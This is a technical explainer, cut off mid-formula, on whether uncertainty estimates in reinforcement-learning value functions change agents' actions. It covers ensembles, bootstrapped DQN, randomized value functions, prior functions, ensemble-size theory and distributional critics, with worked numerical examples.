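# Uncertainty estimates in reinforcement-learning value functions: do they change what agents do?

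## Value estimates, two kinds of uncertainty, and what would show that an agent uses them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Many agents estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring and take the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is usually a single number, but some agents produce several estimates for the same action, or a distribution of possible rewards, and their designers treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. A wide spread can lead the agent to try an action to learn more about it, avoid the action, or hand control to someone else.

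We need evidence to tell whether the spread has these effects and what it measures. It might reflect what the agent has not yet learned, or randomness in the world that learning cannot remove.

### What the agent estimates

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the state was the last four screen images of a video game, the actions were the 4 to 18 moves the game allowed, and the reward was the change in score.

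The agent cares about more than the next reward, so it adds up the later ones too, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. This total is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. "Expected" means averaged over all chance outcomes, so an action that always gives a return of 5 has the same Q-value as one that gives 0 or 10 on a fair coin flip.

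Nobody gives the agent the true Q-values, so it trains on a substitute, the temporal-difference target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the highest estimate at the next state is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network currently outputs 5.0 for the action just taken, training nudges that output upward. Because the target is partly made of another estimate, an error at the next state carries over into this one. The maximum makes this worse because it tends to select estimates that noise has inflated. Much of the work on cautious agents is meant to stop that inflation.

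The deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns in this way, with one output for each of a finite list of actions. Mnih and colleagues stored the agent's past steps in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames, and trained the network on random samples from it so that consecutive, nearly identical frames did not dominate. Later versions compute the target with a copy of the network that is updated only periodically, so the target does not shift every time the network changes. To explore, the 2013 agent sometimes chose actions at random instead of using its estimates. It did this on every step at first, and on one step in ten after the first million frames.

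A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a program cannot list every movement and choose the one with the largest Q-value. Designers instead use two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output actions with high estimates.

### From one number to several

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) points out that a plain DQN outputs one scalar per action and no estimate of uncertainty. If it outputs 5 both for an action it has tried ten thousand times and for one it has never tried, nothing in the output distinguishes the two.

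An uncertainty head adds one or more outputs to the critic, and the designer reads their spread as uncertainty about value. The most common form is an ensemble, in which several networks, or several output heads on one shared network, learn the same task from different random starting weights. Bootstrapped DQN, for instance, splits into ten heads after its shared image-processing layers. A distributional critic is instead designed to predict the spread of returns that can occur.

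The idea predates deep learning. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) traces it to earlier work by Dearden and colleagues, who used Bayesian updating to learn a distribution over Q-values. Their method relied on simplifying assumptions, not all of which fit the problem. An ensemble approximates this Bayesian calculation with less compute.

### The coin

An ensemble's spread and a distributional critic's spread look alike on a plot. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to show why they differ. Suppose an observer sees n heads and n tails, scores a head as 1 and a tail as 0, and wants to estimate both the coin's probability of heads and the result of the next flip.

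The observer's belief about the probability of heads narrows around 0.5 as n grows. If the observer initially considers every probability equally likely, the standard deviation of that belief is about 0.10 after ten heads and ten tails, and about 0.01 after a thousand of each. The prediction for the next flip stays as two spikes, one at 0 and one at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, however large n gets.

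Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more experience can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as a coin flip, and more experience does not reduce it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions between states and the policy's random choices, all of which enter the temporal-difference target.

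Confusing uncertainty about an average with randomness in the payouts leads to bad decisions. Suppose one slot machine always pays 6, and another pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, so its average is 5 and its payouts have a standard deviation of 5. After a thousand pulls of the second machine, the uncertainty about its average is about 0.16. An agent that adds this uncertainty to the average compares 6 with 5.16 and plays the first machine. If it instead adds the standard deviation of the payouts, it compares 6 with 10 and plays the worse machine forever. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) make this point about bandit problems, the formal version of the slot machines, in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) extends the warning to exploration in general, where a variance that combines both kinds of uncertainty can lead an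 agent to places where there is little to learn.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) defines total uncertainty as the average squared gap between an estimate and its targets. The aleatoric part is the average squared gap that the best possible predictor would still have, and the epistemic part is the remainder. For example, predicting a 0.6 chance of heads for a fair coin gives an average squared error of 0.26. The best prediction, 0.5, gives 0.25, so 0.25 of the total is aleatoric and 0.01 is epistemic.

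This is simpler for a coin than for a Q-value, because a Q-value's training targets contain the network's own estimates. A network can therefore match its targets perfectly while the targets are wrong. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) requires an uncertainty estimate to account for uncertainty about the targets as well as for whether the network ever trained on the state. It also notes that learned values can be epistemically uncertain even when the agent has a perfect model of its environment. For example, a chess program knows the exact rules but may still have a poor estimate of who is winning.

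Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition, in which epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that "reducible" is incomplete until one says with which data. Some ignorance remains no matter how much data one collects from the situation in which the system operates, yet one sample from elsewhere removes it. This matters a good deal for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. If the drivers who produced a driving dataset never braked on ice, the agent's uncertainty about what braking on ice does comes from ignorance rather than chance, even though a million more hours of data from the same drivers would not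 remove it.

The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that researchers disagree about how to classify the error that results when a network is too simple to represent the true values. Some count it as aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it from that class of model, while others do not, because a better model would remove it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the two-way split with measures that start from the decision at hand. The split is probably still good enough for asking whether an agent should try an action again, which is most of what exploration needs. It is less reliable as a label for a particular network's output.

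### Four ways to turn a spread into an action

An uncertainty estimate does nothing until some formula uses it. That formula is the action rule, and the same estimates can lead to quite different behaviour under different rules. Suppose an agent has five heads and three actions, and the heads output these Q-values, in order from head 1 to head 5:

| Action | Values from the five heads | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus one deviation | Mean minus one deviation |
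|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 | −0.9 |

The greedy rule picks B because it has the highest mean. The rule does not use the disagreement among the ensemble's estimates, so an agent can have an ensemble and still act as it would without one.

The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for disagreement to the mean. The bonus is λ times the standard deviation, where the designer sets λ. With λ = 1, the agent picks C, the action with the lowest mean, because two heads give it very high estimates and trying it would show whether they are right. Chen and colleagues used this rule to explore Atari games.

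Subtracting the same quantity gives the lower confidence bound. With λ = 1 the agent now picks A, on which all the heads agree.

The remaining rule is to draw one head at random and act greedily on it. Heads 1 and 2 rate A highest, head 3 rates B highest, and heads 4 and 5 rate C highest, so the agent picks A, B and C with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced bootstrapped DQN, in which the agent keeps the sampled head for a whole episode. The agent can then explore deeply, which means following one consistent plan over many steps toward a state it knows little about.

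Whether the bonus or penalty changes the agent's choice depends on the size of λ. In this example, the bonus changes the choice only when λ exceeds about 0.5. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the agent would pick B, as the greedy rule does. The penalty has a lower threshold, about 0.19, because A is only slightly behind B.

Sampling a head also depends on which head gives which value, which the mean and standard deviation don't show. If the row for C is reversed, so that heads 1 and 2 output 10 and the rest output 0, every other number in the table stays the same, and so do the choices of the greedy, bonus and penalty rules. But sampling now chooses A with probability 0, B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5.

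As with the coin, the spread in the row for C could reflect either kind of uncertainty. If 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 are five estimates of an average, at least two of them are badly wrong, and more data should bring them together. If they are five equally likely returns from a distributional critic, then C really does return 10 two times in five, and none of the values is an error. The bonus is calculated the same way in both cases but makes sense only in the first.

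### The designer chooses the response

The bonus rule and the penalty rule differ in sign, and the designer chooses the sign, not the agent. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice. Designers add the ensemble's standard deviation to encourage exploration when the agent can interact with its environment. They subtract it when the agent must learn from a fixed dataset, because the agent will get no new experience to correct an overestimate.

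An agent with a penalty avoids unfamiliar actions because the avoidance is built into its formula. Training supplies the numbers that go into the formula, which may be good or bad, so the avoidance alone is not evidence that the agent has learned to evaluate its own knowledge. An agent could in principle learn to respond to uncertainty without the designer writing the response in advance. Murphy notes that policies with a memory of past observations typically do not plan to gather information, since they have no explicit representation of uncertainty, but that such behaviour can emerge from meta-learning (roughly, training across many tasks so that the agent learns how to learn).

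The penalty may operate only during training. An and colleagues train N critics and use the lowest of their estimates in both the temporal-difference target and the score that the actor learns to maximise. After training, the actor can choose actions by itself, so deleting every critic would not change the agent's behaviour. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running the actor once per state, without consulting anything else, as the most common arrangement in continuous control. Conservative Q-learning, which directly lowers the values of actions unlike those in the data, does not need an ensemble's spread even during training.

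Agents like these may well be cautious, in the sense that training has steered them away from poorly supported actions. But they have no uncertainty signal when they act, so nothing could prompt them to stop or ask for help in a state they have never seen.

Wang and colleagues' own method does use the critics when the agent chooses an action. It generates a set of candidate actions, scores each one by the ensemble's mean minus λ standard deviations plus a term for how typical the action is of the dataset, and executes the action with the highest score. The designer can change λ after training without changing the networks.

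### Five claims that evidence can support

Papers in this area often say that an agent "uses uncertainty". This can mean any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The uncertainty head exists. Reading the code settles this, and it establishes very little. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove, for example, that the spread from dropout (a method that switches off random parts of a network) stays the same if one duplicates the whole dataset. An agent relying on it could not tell one observation from a thousand identical ones.

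2. The spread tracks real error. Where the head reports high uncertainty, the Q-values should in fact be further from the truth. Testing this requires the true values, which researchers can compute in small environments and approximate elsewhere by running the policy many times. Charpentier and colleagues propose easier checks: epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and it should be higher in environments very different from that one. Both are reasonable requirements, but a spread could meet them and still be useless for ranking the actions in a single state.

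3. The action rule reads the spread. This is a question about the formula, and the answer can be "only in training". An ensemble that acts greedily on its mean fails here, however accurate its spread.

4. Changing only that signal changes the actions. This is the causal claim, and it needs an experiment in which everything else stays fixed.

5. The part of the signal that has the effect is epistemic. An agent could respond strongly to its uncertainty head and be responding to noise in the rewards.

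The causal claim is hard to test. To isolate the effect of their bonus, Chen and colleagues compare it with a majority vote among the same kind of heads. This changes both the use of the spread and the way the agent combines the heads. Removing only the bonus, by setting λ to zero, gives the greedy rule, which picks B in the example above, while the vote is a tie between A and C. Osband, Blundell and colleagues compare agents with the same architecture that keep one head for an episode, draw a new head at every step, or act on the ensemble as a whole. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the action rule, although each agent then collects its own data, so the networks eventually differ as well. Changing λ in an already trained agent, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids that problem. It shows how the signal affects the choice of action, but not how it would have affected learning.

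A change in actions would not show that the information in the spread was responsible, because replacing the spread with random numbers of the same size would also change the actions. The useful control is to make this replacement, or to shuffle the spreads among the actions, and see whether the agent explores less well. The spread can affect an agent's actions without tracking error, so a test of one does not replace a test of the other.

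To test the epistemic claim, Charpentier and colleagues suggest comparing two otherwise identical agents. One samples from its estimate of epistemic uncertainty and acts on the sample, and the other does the same with its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If the distinction matters in practice, the first should learn from less experience and cope better with altered environments. The test assumes that the two estimates are separate. If the "epistemic" estimate also includes some of the randomness in the rewards, the first agent might still perform better, but the experimenter would not know which part of the estimate was responsible.

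## How ensembles sample a value function, and what is proved about them

Bootstrapped DQN picks one head at random and acts on it for a whole episode. This approximates Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 and which researchers now use widely on slot-machine problems. A gambler who uses it keeps a probability distribution over each machine's average payout. Before every pull, the gambler draws one possible average from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. The gambler still sometimes plays a machine with a low estimate while its average is uncertain. With more pulls, the distributions narrow and the gambler stops playing the clearly worse machines, whereas an agent that explores by choosing random actions never stops trying the worse options.

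The method can overlook an action that is useful only for the information it gives. Suppose one lever pays nothing, but a single pull lights up a sign naming the best machine. No draw ever ranks that lever highest, so the gambler never pulls it.

### Fitting values to noisy data

Thompson sampling for Q-values needs a distribution over whole value functions, and computing one exactly by Bayes' rule is usually out of reach. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, study a substitute called randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). It produces a random value function by fitting an ordinary one to randomly altered data. Before each episode the agent does the following:

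1. It takes every transition so far (state, action, reward, next state) and adds to each reward a random number with mean 0 and variance v.
2. It draws a random set of parameters from a prior distribution and penalises the fit for straying from them. This is the random regularisation.
3. It fits values to the noisy rewards alone, which gives the value of acting for one step. It then fits values to the noisy reward plus the best one-step value at the next state, which covers two steps, and repeats this up to the planning horizon H.
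4. It acts greedily on the result for the whole episode and then throws it away.

When the agent has tried an action many times, the added noise averages out, so the fitted value barely changes from one episode to the next. After only one try, the noise remains and the value varies widely. In some episodes it comes out too high, and the agent tries the action again.

The noise also reaches earlier states. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues describe a problem with four states and two actions, up and down, in which the agent has nearly unlimited data on everything except going down in state 4, which it has tried once. Over a one-step horizon, only the value of that move is uncertain. Over two steps, the values of going up in state 4 and down in state 3 also become somewhat uncertain, because either move can lead to state 4, where the agent could go down next. Each additional step spreads the uncertainty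 to more distant states, so the agent can set out for state 4 from several moves away, which is called deep exploration.

For this to work, the agent must reuse the same noise in every pass of step 3. With fresh noise each time, a reward would look high in one pass and low in the next, and the errors would partly cancel before they reached the distant states. The agent must also keep its sample for the whole episode. Dearden and colleagues' earlier Bayesian method drew a new sample at every step, so an agent using it could not follow a plan.

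### The regret bound

Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. Bayesian regret is its average over a distribution of possible problems. For a version of RLSVI that stores one value per state and action in a table, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues prove that

Bayesian regret = Õ(H√(|S||A|T))

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps taken, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Since T is under a square root, the average loss per episode shrinks as the agent learns: four times the experience roughly halves it. An agent that explores by random actions can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of states.

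The proof splits the regret in an episode into two parts:

regret = (best possible value − sampled value) + (sampled value − value obtained)

If the sampled values are at least as high as the true optimum on average, the first difference is zero or negative on average. The second difference can be large only if the sampled values are wrong along the path the agent takes. The agent collects data along that path, so it either does well or learns something about its mistake.

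The theorem assumes a good deal:

- Every episode lasts exactly H steps, each step has its own set of states, and rewards are 0 or 1.
- Nature draws the probabilities of what follows each action independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over probabilities. Knowing about one state therefore reveals nothing directly about the dynamics of another.
- The agent keeps all its data and refits everything before every episode.
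- The regret is an average over that prior, so the theorem does not limit the loss on the worst single problem.

The agent in the theorem also starts out optimistic. Its prior sets every action's value at H, the maximum total reward in an episode, and the added noise is large. With ten-step episodes and the weakest prior the theorem allows, an untried action's sampled value has mean 10 and standard deviation 10. The standard deviation of the added noise falls to about 1.7 after a hundred tries and 0.17 after ten thousand. Deep agents rarely start from anything like this, so they lack something the proof relies on.

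The constants are also large. With 100 states, two actions, ten-step episodes and the same weak prior, the tighter of the theorem's two explicit formulas gives a bound on loss that drops below 10 per episode only after about two million episodes. No agent could lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound adds no information until then. The result is more useful for showing how the number of episodes needed for near-optimal behaviour grows, which is in proportion to the number of states. Learning all the transition probabilities generally takes a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, so the agent can behave near-optimally before it has an accurate model.

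### Bootstrapped DQN, step by step

Refitting a deep network from scratch before every episode would cost far too much. The practical alternative is ensemble sampling: train K value functions side by side, each on its own altered version of the data, and draw one of them per episode. Bootstrapped DQN does this with a deep network. In place of noise on the rewards it uses the statistical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing an estimate on random resamples of the same data. Osband, Blundell and colleagues give the algorithm:

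1. Build a network with shared lower layers and K heads.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one head with equal probability and act greedily on it until the episode ends.
3. After each step, draw a mask of K zeros and ones and store it with the transition. Head k trains on the transition only if the k-th entry is 1.
4. During training, draw stored transitions at random. For each one, move every unmasked head toward its own temporal-difference target, computed from a delayed copy of the same head.

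The distribution of the masks determines how closely the method resembles a textbook bootstrap. That bootstrap draws a new dataset of equal size with replacement, so some transitions appear twice or more and about 37% don't appear at all. Masks drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 imitate it best, and fair coin flips are a simpler version. With a mask of all ones, every head trains on all the data and the method is a plain ensemble.

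The bootstrapped DQN algorithm draws a mask for each transition, but the experiments drew one per episode, so each head trained on all of an episode or none of it. For Atari, Osband, Blundell and colleagues found that the amount of data sharing between heads made little difference, and they set every mask to all ones to save computation. Every head then trained on the same data, with no bootstrap resampling. Any disagreement between heads came from their different starting weights and the separate targets those weights produced. This spread is hard to call an estimate of sampling error, though it may still be useful for exploration.

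Sharing layers saves computation (ten heads ran less than 20% slower than an ordinary DQN), but it also makes the heads rely on the same learned features, so they disagree less than separate networks would.

### Why each head needs its own target

If state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward and no discounting, the two states have the same value. An agent that is unsure about the value of state 2 should therefore be just as unsure about the value of state 1.

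Suppose five heads estimate the value of state 2 as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If each head trains on its own target, their estimates for state 1 also become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If they all train on the average target, every estimate for state 1 becomes 5. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about state 1, although it has gained no information about what follows that state.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a version of this for methods that represent each value by a normal distribution. Let the target Y have mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². The agent fits a distribution X, with mean μ and variance σ², by minimising the expected squared difference, and treats X and Y as independent. That expected difference is

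E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

The agent cannot change σ_Y², so it minimises the loss by setting μ = μ_Y and σ² = 0. Its estimate for state 1 then has the same mean as its estimate for state 2, but no uncertainty. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove this in their Lemma 2, and it holds even if the agent's distribution for state 2 is correct. The error comes from assuming that the two values are independent, when they are the same unknown quantity. They say that most methods that applied variational inference (a way of approximating Bayesian beliefs by optimisation) to reinforcement learning used exactly this loss.

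Separate targets avoid the problem because head 4's value for state 1 depends on head 4's own value for state 2. They do not ensure that the values at state 2 are sensible. If all five heads agree there for no good reason, separate targets pass that agreement back to state 1, just as they would disagreement.

### Randomized prior functions

The bootstrap resamples only data the agent has already seen. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another pays 10 a fifth of the time, and the agent's only pull of the second machine paid 0. Every bootstrap estimate of the second machine is then 0, so an agent relying on these estimates never plays it again, even though its average payout is 2. Likewise, if the agent has not yet found any reward in an environment, all heads can learn to output zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been.

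Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer fix this by adding to each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never train. Member k's Q-value is the sum

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a)

where f_k is the trainable network and p_k is the fixed one, the prior function. Training adjusts f_k to reduce the usual temporal-difference loss, with the sum in both places where a Q-value appears:

loss = Σ [ r + γ · max (f_k⁻ + p_k)(s′, a′) − (f_k + p_k)(s, a) ]²

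The minus sign on f_k⁻ marks the delayed copy. Member k receives each transition for training with probability one half, and the sum runs over the transitions it receives. The agent draws a member for each episode, as in bootstrapped DQN.

If p_k outputs 3 for some action and the value estimated from the data is 5, f_k learns to output 2. In another member, whose prior outputs −1 for that action, the trained function learns to output 6, so both members predict 5. Where there are no data, f_k is not trained to cancel p_k, so the members' predictions still differ. The prior functions need not contain any knowledge of the task, and it is very unlikely that any of them encodes a good policy. The agent can still explore if, whenever it reaches the edge of what it has seen, some member assigns a high enough value to going further.

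Lemma 3 in the same paper justifies the procedure in the setting where the value is a linear function of known features, the noise is normal with known variance, and the prior is also normal. Fitting noisy data plus a random prior function then gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution Bayes' rule gives from the prior and the data.

A case with one unknown number shows how. Let the prior for the number have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose three measurements with noise variance 1 give 3, 4 and 5. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 12/4 = 3 and variance 1/4. For the sampling procedure, draw a prior value p and three noise terms w₁, w₂ and w₃, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalised fit comes out at

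(12 + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + p) / 4

Its mean is 3 and its variance is 4/16 = 1/4, as Bayes' rule requires. Both the random prior value and the noise on the data are necessary. Without the noise, the variance would be only 1/16. With neither noise nor a prior, every member would output 4.

The lemma covers both adding a random function to the output and penalising the weights for moving away from a random starting point. These procedures are equivalent in a linear model but differ in deep networks, where adding a random function led to much better exploration in the experiments. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer conjecture that this is because a penalty spread over a huge number of weights has little effect on the output. The lemma gives no reason to prefer either procedure. It also assumes that the targets are measurements with independent noise, whereas a Q-value's targets come from the agent's own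 estimates.

The same example shows that an agent relying on dropout can fail to become more certain when repeated measurements agree. If the agent sees each of the three measurements twice, as six separate readings, the posterior variance falls from 1/4 to 1/7, but dropout's spread stays the same. This is because dropout training minimises the average loss over the dataset, and copying every entry doesn't change that average. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call this result, their Lemma 1, somewhat contrived. A later variant tunes the dropout rate to the data, which helps in the long run but comes with no guarantee about how quickly the spread shrinks.

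### How many members are enough?

RLSVI draws new noise for every episode, whereas an ensemble reuses K fixed members. To justify a small K, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer cited a 2017 analysis by Lu and Van Roy. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) say in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* that the proof in that analysis is incorrect.

Newer proofs concern linear bandits, a generalisation of the slot machines. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. There are no later states whose values the agent must pass back to earlier ones. Even this case is difficult to analyse, because the ensemble members choose the actions that produce the data they all train on, which makes their errors depend on one another.

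*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first useful guarantee. It requires about d log T members for T rounds, whereas the best earlier result required a number that grew at least in proportion to T, which largely defeats the purpose of an ensemble. However, the paper's regret bound grew as d^(5/2)√T, a factor of d worse than the bound for Thompson sampling. Janz and colleagues removed that factor with about the same number of members, so an ensemble can match the known rate for Thompson sampling, d^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors.

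They also prove that an ensemble with d/2 members or fewer can fail, with regret that grows in proportion to time. The update rule explains why when actions may point in any direction. Each member starts from a random vector, and every action the agent takes is a combination of those starting vectors. With five members and ten dimensions, the agent's actions all lie in a five-dimensional subspace. If the rewarding direction lies outside that subspace, the agent never finds it, however much experience it gets.

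Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduce the sufficient ensemble size to about d log d + d log log T. Their algorithm redraws every member's noise whenever the accumulated data have grown substantially in some direction (doubled, in the main theorem). For d = 10 and a million rounds, d log T is about 138 and the new expression is about 49, before constants. When the number of actions is finite and not too large, they also prove lower regret than earlier work on ensembles did.

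Constants again make a large difference. The theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000 · d · log(T/δ) members, where d is the number of dimensions, T the number of rounds and δ the allowed chance of failure. With ten dimensions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, that is about 276,000 members, while their impossibility result rules out only five or fewer. Bootstrapped DQN used ten heads on Atari. These theorems don't establish whether ten is enough there, and it isn't clear what d would be for a network that learns its own features. Redrawing the noise is also easy in a linear model, which has a formula for the refitted weights, but a deep network would need retraining. Janz and colleagues leave the extension to nonlinear models open.

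### One network in place of many

An ensemble is one case of an epistemic neural network, a network that takes a random index as an extra input. Each value of the index gives a complete value function, and the spread over random indices is the uncertainty estimate. The index is the number of the head in an ensemble and the pattern of switched-off units in dropout. Sampling value functions therefore does not require K separate copies of the network or any part of it. A network can meet this definition and still give a poor uncertainty estimate, as dropout does.

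Schmitt and colleagues give an example that uses a single set of weights. Their agent estimates how uncertain each weight is given the data and, before each episode, adds random noise to each weight in proportion to that uncertainty. The noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The method requires one extra gradient calculation per update. They justify it with a classical theorem that posteriors become normal as data accumulate, but acknowledge that neural networks in reinforcement learning do not meet all the theorem's conditions.

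Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, measure uncertainty without sampling value functions at all. Their method, UVU, starts from a fixed random network g and invents a reward for every transition:

invented reward = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy under study would take next. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, everything cancels except the starting value g(s, a), so g is exactly the value function for the invented reward. A second network u, starting from different random weights, learns that value function by temporal differences. The squared gap (u − g)² is the uncertainty estimate. "Universal" refers to an additional input to both networks that specifies which policy or task to evaluate.

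Suppose the data contain only action a in a chain of states, and the policy under study takes action b in state 3. The network never trains on that action, so u and g still differ there, say by 2. With γ = 0.7, training leaves a gap of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 at state 2 and 0.98 at state 1. These gaps remain despite plenty of data on action a in both states, because the policy soon takes an action that the data don't contain. An older method, random network distillation, trains u to copy g directly on the visited states and actions. Its gap at states 1 and 2 would be close to zero, because it depends only on how well the data cover the current state and action.

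An ensemble would behave like UVU here. Its members would keep their random starting values for action b in state 3, and their disagreement would pass back to states 2 and 1 with the same factors. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, the expected value of half the squared gap equals the variance across an ensemble of independently initialised value networks. The squared gap is halved because u and g both start at random, and the difference between two independent random numbers has twice the variance of one.

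A UVU network with a single head still estimates variance less accurately than a large ensemble. In the same limit, the average gap over M heads has the same distribution as the variance calculated from M + 1 networks. One head is therefore as informative as two networks, and its typical error is larger than the variance being estimated. The typical error falls to about 45% with ten heads and about 12% with 128. UVU saves computation because a head requires less of it than a whole network.

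### What the infinite-width result leaves open

The theorem equates UVU with an ensemble, but it does not show that the ensemble's variance is the right measure of ignorance. The formula gives some reason to doubt that it is, since the observed rewards do not appear in it. Noisy rewards therefore cannot inflate the estimate, but the estimate can also be too low. Suppose γ is 0 and the agent has seen one coin flip, which came up heads and paid 1. In the limit every network fits that observation exactly, so the variance is zero, although one flip is very little evidence about the coin. The networks all train on the same unaltered data, without the noise that Lemma 3 requires for a correct posterior.

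Zanger and colleagues list the idealisations in their analysis. Infinitely wide networks of this kind do not learn new features. Ordinary deep networks do, and those features determine which unfamiliar states they treat as similar to familiar ones. The analysis also assumes infinitely small training steps on the whole dataset at once, without a delayed copy of the network for computing targets. It assumes that training converges, which temporal-difference learning does not always do. Finally, it keeps the data and the policy fixed, whereas an exploring agent changes both, because its uncertainty affects where it goes and therefore what data it collects.

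Heads that share layers are statistically dependent in a network of ordinary size, so ten heads may carry less information than the formula for ten heads suggests. This dependence disappears in the limit of infinite network size, where sharing layers is harmless.

Some evidence from finite networks suggests that UVU's uncertainty estimates resemble those of ensembles. On a small chain, the variance of a 128-member ensemble and the gaps of a 128-headed UVU network were high in the same early states and for the same policies. In a task where the agent could decline assignments, UVU's scores also rose with network width much as those of ensembles did. This shows that the estimates were about equally useful for choosing which assignments to decline, but two methods could rank assignments alike and still give different uncertainty estimates for each one.

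## What a distributional critic learns, and why its spread is not ignorance

Each member of an ensemble estimates the average return, whereas a distributional critic estimates the whole return distribution. It trains on the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Z is the return as a random quantity, and its mean is the Q-value. R, S′ and A′ are the random reward, next state and next action. The symbol =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution, although they may differ on any one occasion. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state from which the return is 0 or 10 with equal chance. With γ = 0.9, the return from that action is 1 or 10. An ordinary critic would store the mean, 5.5, a return that never occurs.

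Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. They prove that for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation converges to the true return distribution from any starting guess. When the agent is also improving its policy, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns −1 or 1 with equal chance. Their means are equal, so a tie-breaking rule could keep switching between them, and the predicted spread one step earlier would then switch between 0 and 1 forever, even though the agent would not be gaining or losing any knowledge.

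### Three ways to represent the distribution

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so the designer must choose how to represent one. C51, introduced by Bellemare and colleagues, uses 51 fixed returns, called atoms, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. The network outputs a probability for each atom. The returns in the target usually fall between atoms, so a projection step splits each return's probability between the two nearest atoms, with more going to the nearer. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where m is the projected target and p is the prediction.

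In a version of the example above with only three atoms, at 0, 5 and 10, the target puts probability 0.5 on a return of 1 and 0.5 on a return of 10. The return of 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability goes to 0 and one fifth to 5. The projected target therefore puts probability 0.4 on 0, 0.1 on 5 and 0.5 on 10. If the network gives each atom probability 1/3, a training step raises the probabilities of 0 and 10 and lowers that of 5.

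The projection keeps the mean at 5.5 but raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 4.7, so part of C51's spread comes from how it represents the return distribution.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, do the reverse: they fix the probabilities and let the returns move. Their agent, QR-DQN, outputs N returns per action, each with probability 1/N. Each output estimates one quantile, the value that the return falls below with a given probability τ. The loss for an error u = target − estimate is

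loss = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0

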